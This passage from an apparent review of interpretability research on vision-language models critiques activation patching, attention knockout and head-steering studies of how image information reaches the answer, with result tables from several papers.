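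As noted earlier, such a donor is unlikely to produce a flip, and this is true at each of the three positions Zhang patched. Suppose the model misses a dog in the receiver's picture and correctly says that the donor's picture has no chair. Only a "yes" about the dog would then count as a flip.

| State copied from the donor | What it carries | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| First token | the same as in the receiver, because it can't attend to the picture or question | "no" |
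| Last image token | a small part of the donor's picture | "no" |
| Last token, early layer | little about the answer, which later layers still compute from the receiver | "no", as before |
| Last token, final layer | the donor's complete answer | "no", from the donor |

Patching the first token could never have worked, because its state is identical in every run. Copying the last token's state after the final layer must reproduce the donor's answer, which Zhang's definition counts as a failure. With the patches between these two cases, the model combines two computations that both lead to "no". It could still output "yes" if they interact in an unusual way, but a normal transfer of the donor's answer would never count as a flip.

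The same runs might have been informative if Zhang had measured the logit difference. If the receiver's middle layers support "yes" and the donor's support "no", the patch removes the support for "yes". A lower logit for "yes" would then show that the model had been using that support, even though the answer stays "no". But in LLaVA, the donor's middle layers probably support "yes" too, so the patch would probably remove nothing.

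A better donor would be the same photograph with the dog erased, paired with the same question. A researcher could start with pictures for which the model answers correctly, copy states in both directions, and look for the layers where copying changes the answer to match the donor's. The researcher could then repeat the test on the errors and compare the changes in logit difference.

### The one head that worked

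Zhang also patched individual attention heads. In InternVL3-8B, patching head 2 of layer 20 at the last token corrected 13 of 50 answers. A second sample of 50 pairs gave the following results.

| Replacement | Corrected answers |
|---|---|
| Donor's output for this head | 16 of 50 |
| Random vector of the same length | 7 of 50 |
| Zeros | 5 of 50 |
| Donor's output for another head in layer 20 | 0 of 50 |
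| Donor's output for head 2 of layer 19 | 3 of 50 |

The second sample makes it unlikely that this head stood out only because Zhang searched so many heads. The head's location clearly matters, but the evidence that the donor's content matters is weaker, since the difference from a random vector could be due to chance (p = 0.056). Some of the corrections may come simply from disrupting a head that had pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

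Zhang takes this head as evidence that the method can detect causal heads. But the donor and the receiver had originally given the same answer, which was wrong for the receiver, so the patch moved the model away from the answer they shared. This suggests that the head opposes the model's answer. Finding such a head doesn't show that the method could detect one that transfers the right answer.

### What a null result can show

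If none of n pairs flips, the upper end of an exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the flip rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). Zhang's results for whole-layer states follow.

| Model | Flips | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 of 50 | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 of 44 | 8.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | at most 1 of 50 at any location | 10.6% |

All three upper limits exceed the 5 per cent that Zhang set as the threshold for a real effect. Ruling out a 5 per cent flip rate would take at least 72 pairs without a flip. The search over Qwen's heads reused about 50 pairs across its 12,600 patched runs, so its sample is much smaller than the number of runs. The stated numbers of layers, positions, heads and pairs multiply to 100,800 runs, not 12,600, so it isn't clear which heads the search covered.

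Adding more pairs would not fix the choice of donor. These results show only that copying single states from opposite-answer donors rarely corrects an error. "Not causally active" is therefore too strong, even though Zhang limits the claim to standard patching and accepts that a finer method could overturn it.

To support a broader conclusion, a researcher first has to show that the experiment can detect an effect. The simplest check is to patch a location where the architecture guarantees one, such as the last token after the final layer. Zhang's experiment would fail this check because the guaranteed result doesn't count as a flip.

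Even a patch that passes the check can miss a state that matters. Several positions may carry the same information, so the researcher has to patch them together as well as separately. Restoring a state and removing it can also give different results, as they did for the heads in GPT-2 that detect a repeated name. A null result is therefore convincing only if the logit difference barely changes both when the state is restored and when it is removed, with a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any meaningful effect.

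### Missing or unused evidence

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model has the visual evidence for the right answer but still gets it wrong. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in roughly 6,000 photographs. One probe applied the logit lens at every layer to the image tokens inside the object's outline, and compared the rank of the right word, such as "red", with those of the alternatives. A second probe checked whether the model had located the object.

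Both probes found evidence in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's. But a probe can also detect evidence that isn't there, so the researchers calculated a lower bound. Let e be the true share of errors with evidence, m the share in which the probe finds none, and m′ that share after adding noise to the object. They assume that the probe finds nothing at least as often when evidence is truly missing as it does in the noisy pictures. Then

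m ≥ m′(1 − e), and therefore e ≥ 1 − m/m′.

For LLaVA, m is 0.156 and the lower bound is 77.5 per cent, which implies that m′ is about 0.69. The lower bound for Qwen is 61.0 per cent.

The assumption could fail if the probe can produce the colour from the object's identity alone. Image tokens that clearly show a banana might rank "yellow" highly even if they contain no information about this banana's colour. Noise would remove this effect too, because it makes the banana harder to recognise. The probe would then find nothing in a smaller share of the original pictures without colour evidence than of the noisy ones. If that share were only half, LLaVA's lower bound would drop to 69 per cent, and if it were 30 per cent, the bound would drop to 48 per cent.

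An intervention by Veikherman and colleagues gives some support for the distinction between missing and unused evidence. They increased the attention from the text tokens to the object, which corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors in which the probe had found evidence, but only 12 per cent of the others. It also made 4.7 per cent of the correct answers wrong. The difference in correction rates suggests that the probe identifies errors that are easier to correct, although most errors with evidence were not corrected.

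These percentages don't apply directly to POPE. Veikherman and colleagues suggest extending their method to questions about whether an object is present, but did not test this. The method would suit cases where a model misses an object, such as a dog, because the probe can test for evidence of the dog. When a model reports a dog that isn't there, the probe would have to test for false evidence of one.

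## Routes from image to answer

Evidence in the image tokens can affect an answer only if it reaches the last token of the prompt. On the direct route, the last token attends to the image tokens. On the text-mediated route, the information moves first to the question tokens, and the last token attends to those. Researchers who blocked attention to find out which route the information takes reached opposite conclusions.

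### Blocking attention between tokens

Attention knockout stops one group of positions from attending to another. In each head, the researcher sets the scores for the chosen pairs to minus infinity before the softmax function turns scores into weights. The blocked weights become zero, and the others grow so that the total is still 1. For example, if a position gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three others, blocking the 0.5 leaves weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Knockout removes these connections without needing a second input, but it can produce states that the model never reaches on its own.

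In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 a set of 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?" They started the model's reply with "It is a" and let it supply the next word. The table shows the share of correct answers that stayed correct when the last token could not attend to certain image tokens.

| Layers blocked | The object and adjacent tokens | All other image tokens |
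|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 5 to 14 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 11 to 20 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 15 to 24 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 21 to 31 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| All | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Neo and colleagues concluded that the last token takes information about the object directly from the object's image tokens in the middle to late layers. But two thirds of the answers survived even when they blocked this direct route in every layer. The information could then have come through the question, through the words "It is", or from image tokens further away. They did not test what happens when the question can't attend to the image.

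They did test the earlier suggestion that the last image tokens summarise the picture. Stopping the bottom row of image tokens from attending to the rest changed no answers. That row contains 24 of the roughly 36 tokens in question, so the result is evidence against the suggestion but does not quite rule it out.

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found instead that image information reaches the answer through the text of the question. They tested four LLaVA models on six kinds of question about photographs, blocking attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measuring the relative change in the probability of the right answer. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, stopping the last token from attending to the image hardly changed this probability. Stopping the question from attending to the image lowered it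 by about 60 per cent on average in the first few layers, and by about 21 per cent around layer 10 for four of the six kinds of question. The early drop came mostly from blocking attention to image tokens outside the relevant objects, and the later drop mostly from blocking attention to the objects themselves.

The evidence is less clear for the last step of the route. Stopping the last token from attending to the question lowered the probability by up to 30 per cent in the middle layers. But this blocks access to the question itself as well as to any visual information the question tokens have picked up. Without access to the choice between "wood" and "metal", a model would do badly even if it got the material directly from the image.

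Two other knockout studies blocked different attention paths. *What's in the Image?* (2024) stopped the words of a model's reply from attending to the image, which left the prompt as the only source of visual information. Salazar and colleagues cite it as evidence that the prompt's tokens can hold enough information to describe the image. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) stopped every token after the image from attending to the object, which blocks both routes at once. In LLaVA models, this hurt performance when applied in the early to middle layers but had little effect in later layers, presumably because the necessary information had already reached the tokens after the image.

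### Copying one picture's information into another run

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar and colleagues object that knocking out a connection tests whether a model can answer without it, not whether the model normally uses it. They instead patched states between two pictures that call for different answers to the same question.

| Task | Example question | Difference between drawings | Difference between photographs |
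|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | What is the person holding? | the shape, in the same colour and place | a different object |
| Spatial relation | Where is the cup in relation to the plate? | one of two shapes moves | mirrored |
| Localisation | Where is the dog in the image? | the only shape moves | mirrored |

They kept only pairs where the model answered correctly for both pictures. They then copied states from the run on B into the run on A for one of three groups of tokens: the image tokens, the words of the question, or the last token. Their restoration score is the recovery score introduced earlier, computed from the probability of B's answer and limited to values between 0 and 1.

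The main test patched the question's words at every layer. Image tokens come before the question and can't attend to it, so they still described A. The last token could therefore draw on image tokens that described A or on question words that carried information from B, and the answer showed which had more influence. The results for Qwen3-VL-4B follow.

| Task | Pictures | Pairs | Answer followed the image tokens | Answer followed the question's words |
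|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | drawings | 200 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| | photographs | 61 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Spatial relation | drawings | 200 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| | photographs | 959 | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Localisation | drawings | 200 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| | photographs | 1,770 | 10.1% | 89.9% |

Patching one layer at a time gave matching results. For spatial relations, the information was first in the image tokens, then in the question's words, and finally in the last token. For recognition, patching the question's words had no effect at any layer.

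Localisation took different routes in drawings and photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a photograph the model first has to find the object among others. A drawing contains a single shape on a white background, so the model can report its position without using the name in the question. The main results also held for InternVL3.5-4B and for Qwen3-VL models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, but LLaVA-1.5-7B used the question's words for localisation in drawings as well as photographs.

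Rewording the spatial and localisation questions in four ways left the dominant route unchanged, but listing the possible answers in recognition questions made the question's words part of the route. This may explain part of the disagreement between the knockout studies. Neo and colleagues asked open questions, while three of the six kinds of question that Zhang and colleagues used offer two answers, such as "wood or metal".

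### Blocking one route leaves another

Salazar and colleagues then repeated the knockouts on the same model, blocking one connection at a time in every layer. The table gives accuracy on photographs and the change, in percentage points, when each connection is blocked.

| Task | Accuracy | Last token can't attend to image | Question can't attend to image | Last token can't attend to question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
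| Recognition | 97.9 | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Spatial relation | 85.1 | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localisation | 55.7 | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

The patching results indicate that recognition normally depends on the direct route, yet blocking that route did not impair recognition. A researcher who had only the knockout results would correctly conclude that the last token does not need to attend to the image, but might also infer, contrary to the patching results, that it normally takes no information from the image.

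One experiment checked whether the states at the question's words could carry enough information about the image to answer the question. It gave the model a picture of random noise and patched in those states from a run on the original photograph. The model recognised the object in 81.9 per cent of cases, and correctly answered 94.9 per cent of the spatial questions and 95.8 per cent of the localisation questions. With a plain black picture instead of noise, recognition rose to 91.7 per cent.

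Salazar and colleagues describe this as rerouting and compare it to the backup heads in GPT-2. But the states they patched in came from an ordinary run with nothing blocked, and those states already contained enough information to name the object. The question's words therefore seem to pick up the object's identity every time, not only once the direct route has closed, as "rerouting" suggests. Closing that route changes how much the model relies on those words.

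The last column of the table shows that accuracy on spatial relations hardly fell even when the last token could not attend to the question. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the information passed through the special tokens that mark the end of the question and the start of the reply, which they never blocked, or that the model used the direct route. The direct route can't be the whole explanation, because image tokens come before the question and so contain nothing about which two objects it names. The last token must have got that information elsewhere, probably from the special tokens.

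### Does patching avoid the problem?

Paired patching leaves every connection open, so the model doesn't have to use another route. But it creates a conflict that no ordinary input would produce, because the image tokens carry information about one picture and the question tokens about another. The effect of patching one source depends on what the other contains. For recognition, the states at the question tokens almost never determined the answer when the image tokens represented a different object, but usually did when the image was noise.

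The score can also be near zero when the question's words do contribute to the answer. Suppose the image tokens contribute 9 to the logit difference between A's answer and B's, and the question's words contribute 6. In the ordinary run on A, the difference is 15. After the patch, the question's words contribute 6 towards B's answer instead, so the difference is 9 − 6 = 3 and the model still gives A's answer. If these are the only two answers, B's probability rises from almost nothing to 0.05, and the restoration score is also 0.05. Measured by logit difference, the recovery would be (15 − 3) / (15 + 15) = 0.4, which is the share that the question's words contribute. These invented logit differences are large, but Qwen3-VL's may have been large too, because it recognised every shape in the drawings.

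Salazar and colleagues never patched the special tokens. An object's identity could therefore pass from the image to these tokens and then to the last token, and their results would look the same as if it had passed directly. Patching the special tokens as a fourth group would distinguish the two routes.

LLaVA-1.5-7B poses the hardest problem for the two-route account. In the patching experiments, it seemed to recognise objects by the direct route, as Qwen3-VL did. But when the question tokens were blocked from attending to the image, its accuracy on recognising shapes fell from 100 to 24.5 per cent, the same as its score with a black picture. Blocking the supposedly direct route lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point.

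The question's states may encode where the shape is, which was the same in both pictures because the paired drawings had different shapes in the same colour and place. If the last token uses that location to read the shape from the image, swapping the question's states between the two runs would change nothing, while cutting the question off from the image would ruin the answer. Alternatively, the knockout may have damaged the question's states, since LLaVA never normally processes a question that can't attend to its picture. A patch from a drawing with a different shape in a different place would help to tell these explanations apart.

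### Restoring the text is the same as corrupting the image

Bhutani and colleagues divided the prompt differently in their study of damaged photographs. Their text group contains every position after the image, including the special tokens and the last token, so their results can't separate the direct route from the text-mediated one. The results can show how long the image tokens continue to matter.

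One study tested seven models on photographs with added blur, noise or low light, at strengths chosen to lower accuracy by about 15 points. Each model had 61 to 85 photographs from the MMBench benchmark that it answered correctly when they were clean and wrongly when they were damaged. At the first layer tested, restoring all the image tokens corrected 92 to 100 per cent of these errors, and restoring all the text tokens corrected 1 to 3 per cent. At the last layer tested, restoring the image tokens corrected 0 to 2 per cent, and restoring the text tokens corrected 99 to 100 per cent.

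After any layer, the prompt's states consist of a prefix P before the image, the image tokens I and the text tokens T. The prefix can't attend to the image, so it is the same in both runs. I and T therefore cover everything that differs between the runs, which makes one of their tests redundant.

| Run | Prefix | Image tokens | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | P | clean | clean |
| Corrupted | P | corrupted | corrupted |
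| Clean, with the image tokens corrupted | P | corrupted | clean |
| Corrupted, with the text tokens restored | P | corrupted | clean |

The last two rows are identical, and the later layers compute the answer from these states alone. Corrupting the image in the clean run must therefore give the same output as restoring the text in the corrupted run, so running both is a check on the code but doesn't provide additional evidence.

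The identity also links the repair rates to the interaction defined earlier. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. By selection, every case scores 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Let R(image) and R(text) be the shares of cases that each restoration repairs. For the image tokens,

pure indirect effect = R(image)

total indirect effect = 1 − R(text)

interaction = 1 − R(text) − R(image).

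The interaction is −1 if either group alone can repair every answer, as in the earlier example of redundancy. It is zero if only the image tokens can repair them, as in the first layers, or only the text tokens can, as in the last layers.

### The redundancy band

Bhutani and colleagues looked for the layer at which restoring the text starts to repair at least half of the cases and the layer at which restoring the image stops doing so. They first adjusted both repair rates slightly for their values at the start of the language model. In all seven models, the text layer came before the image layer, and between them restoring either the text or the image repaired at least half of the cases. Bhutani and colleagues call the layers in between a redundancy band.

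| Model | Layers | Text sufficient from | Image sufficient until | Width of band | Attention needed until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 32 | 8.71 | 10.03 | 1.32 | 10.09 |
| Qwen2-VL | 28 | 12.33 | 14.09 | 1.76 | 12.94 |
| InternVL3.5 | 36 | 14.10 | 17.38 | 3.29 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 | 32 | 9.57 | 12.95 | 3.38 | not tested |
| Gemma 4 | 48 | 22.04 | 26.39 | 4.36 | 22.25 |
| Idefics3 | 32 | 8.57 | 10.56 | 1.99 | not tested |
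| Mistral 3.1 | 40 | 13.13 | 15.60 | 2.47 | not tested |

The decimals come from interpolating between layers. Copying in a residual stream should produce a band like this, because the image tokens keep their information when the text tokens copy it. For a few layers, the text tokens already hold enough information to answer, while enough attention layers remain for restored image tokens to correct text tokens that lack it.

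The interaction is negative inside the band because the two repair rates add up to more than 1. But "sufficient" here means sufficient for half of the photographs. If each restoration repairs 70 per cent, the interaction is −0.4, and we can be sure only that at least 40 per cent of the photographs can be repaired by either restoration alone. At the edges of the band, this minimum may be much smaller.

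The last column comes from a knockout experiment in which Bhutani and colleagues stopped the text from attending to the image from a given layer onwards in a clean run. They found the layer after which half of the image-dependent answers survived. This layer is at the late end of the band in LLaVA and near the early end in Gemma. Two researchers using different methods on Gemma could therefore place the transfer of information four layers apart. The difference in Gemma also seems to depend on the benchmark. On GQA, another set of questions about photographs, restoring the image stopped working at layer 22.4, close to the attention result of 22.6.

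Bhutani and colleagues also predicted the layer at which restoring the image stops working, without testing the model in question on damaged photographs. They replaced the image-token states in a clean run with those from a grey picture and found the layer at which half of the image-dependent answers survived. With a correction estimated from the other six models, this method predicted the seventh model's layer with an average error of 1.53 layers, compared with 3.65 when they assumed the same relative depth for every model.

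### How few image tokens are enough?

Restoring the whole image shows when a repair is possible. To measure how much of the image a repair needs, Bhutani and colleagues used attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate described earlier, to rank the tokens by how much restoring each one alone would favour the clean run's answer. In the four models tested that have a vision encoder, restoring the 12 to 23 highest-ranked tokens inside the encoder repaired half as many answers as restoring all of them. Restoring tokens in random order took 89 to 200 tokens to repair the same number of answers.

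Fewer tokens were enough after the connector. LLaVA needed about 11 of 576 and InternVL3.5 about 4 of 256. In models that merge patches, the number fell partly because each remaining token covers more of the picture. Gemma 4, which has no encoder, needed about 22 of 280 in an early language layer.

These numbers are for a small set of tokens chosen to work for each photograph, so they don't show that the model ignores the other tokens. The ranking was also not always the best one, since ranking tokens by gradient size alone required fewer of them inside the encoders of Qwen2-VL and Qwen3.5.

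Experiments that remove tokens support the same conclusion. Neo and colleagues replaced image tokens with an average token before they entered LLaVA-1.5. Replacing the object's tokens and their neighbours, about 33 on average, turned 87 per cent of the model's correct answers to 100 questions into wrong ones, while replacing 40 random tokens changed none. However, they chose simple pictures with small objects for their larger tests, so a question about a whole scene would presumably depend on more tokens.

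Bhutani and colleagues tested their repairs only on artificially damaged photographs, because the method needs a clean copy of each one. They found that Restormer, a program that removes noise without access to the original, could partly replace the clean copy. Its output corrected 57 per cent of the noise-related errors that clean image states could repair in LLaVA, and 70 per cent in Qwen2-VL. Copying in image states from the denoised photographs stopped working at about the same depth as copying in clean ones. Past that depth, it repaired none of the errors in LLaVA and 9 per cent in Qwen2-VL.

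They also used only multiple-choice questions. In the experiments by Salazar and colleagues, listing the answers involved the question's words in recognition, so the text might become sufficient later for open-ended questions, though nobody has yet measured the band for these.

### Steering the heads that tell left from right

If patching finds the components that carry spatial information, strengthening them should correct some spatial mistakes. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) tested this in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They used pairs of pictures in which two objects swap places, with questions about left and right, above and below, and in front and behind. They restored each attention head at every token position and measured how much of the logit difference this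 recovered.

No single head in the vision encoders mattered much, although restoring the encoder's entire output recovered at least 98 per cent of the logit difference. In the language layers, a few heads in the middle and later part of each network had large effects. Stöhr and colleagues ranked the heads by these effects, then replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads with their averages. Replacing 1 head in Gemma 3, 7 in Ministral 3 or 12 in InternVL3.5 was typically enough to remove 90 per cent of the logit difference. When heads were replaced in random order, it took 91, 208 and 576 respectively. Other heads did not make up for the loss, although they had in GPT-2. But keeping only the highest-ranked heads and averaging out all the others preserved none of the difference, so these heads were necessary but not sufficient. At least 71 per cent of the heads had to stay intact to keep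 half of the difference.

To steer a head, they computed its average output μ and a direction v of length one, from its average output for one answer to its average output for the opposite answer. They then replaced its output h with

h′ = h + 2.75 · ((h − μ) · v) v.

The rule multiplies the head's departure from its average along v by 3.75. For example, a lean of 0.4 towards "left" becomes 1.5. This can correct an answer when the head leans the right way and the rest of the model outweighs it, but it makes the mistake worse when the head leans the wrong way.

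After steering, average accuracy across all the spatial tasks rose by 7.9 percentage points in Gemma, 6.5 in Ministral and 1.4 in InternVL. For left and right alone, accuracy before and after steering was as follows.

| Pictures | Gemma 3-4B | Ministral 3-3B | InternVL3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 87.7 → 98.6 | 67.3 → 88.6 | 100 → 100 |
| Squares | 88.3 → 92.3 | 69.0 → 88.2 | 100 → 100 |
| Triangles | 84.5 → 98.6 | 76.7 → 89.1 | 100 → 100 |
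| Computer-generated 3D scenes | 88.1 → 93.3 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Photographs | 70.5 → 73.9 | 84.6 → 84.1 | 100 → 99.8 |

Steering clearly improved left-right answers about flat shapes in the two models that made mistakes. On photographs, it helped Gemma a little and Ministral not at all. The larger gains on photographs came from the other directions. Accuracy on above-below questions rose by 8 to 13 points in all three models.

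Steering the same number of randomly chosen heads changed average accuracy by no more than 0.4 points, so the choice of heads matters. The steering rule also matters, since adding a fixed vector to the same chosen heads, as earlier methods do, produced no average gain in any of the models. Stöhr and colleagues recommend choosing heads by their causal effect instead of by what a probe can decode from them, but they did not compare their results with steering probe-chosen heads.

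Their claim that steering does not harm general question answering is slightly overstated. On yes-or-no questions unrelated to direction, accuracy fell by up to 1.2 points in Gemma, 1.5 in Ministral and 3.3 in InternVL, depending on the benchmark and on which pictures were used to compute μ and v. For InternVL, which already answered nearly all the spatial questions correctly, the loss could outweigh the gain. Gemma answered questions about front and behind at chance, and steering changed almost nothing there, presumably because the chosen head had no consistent lean to amplify.
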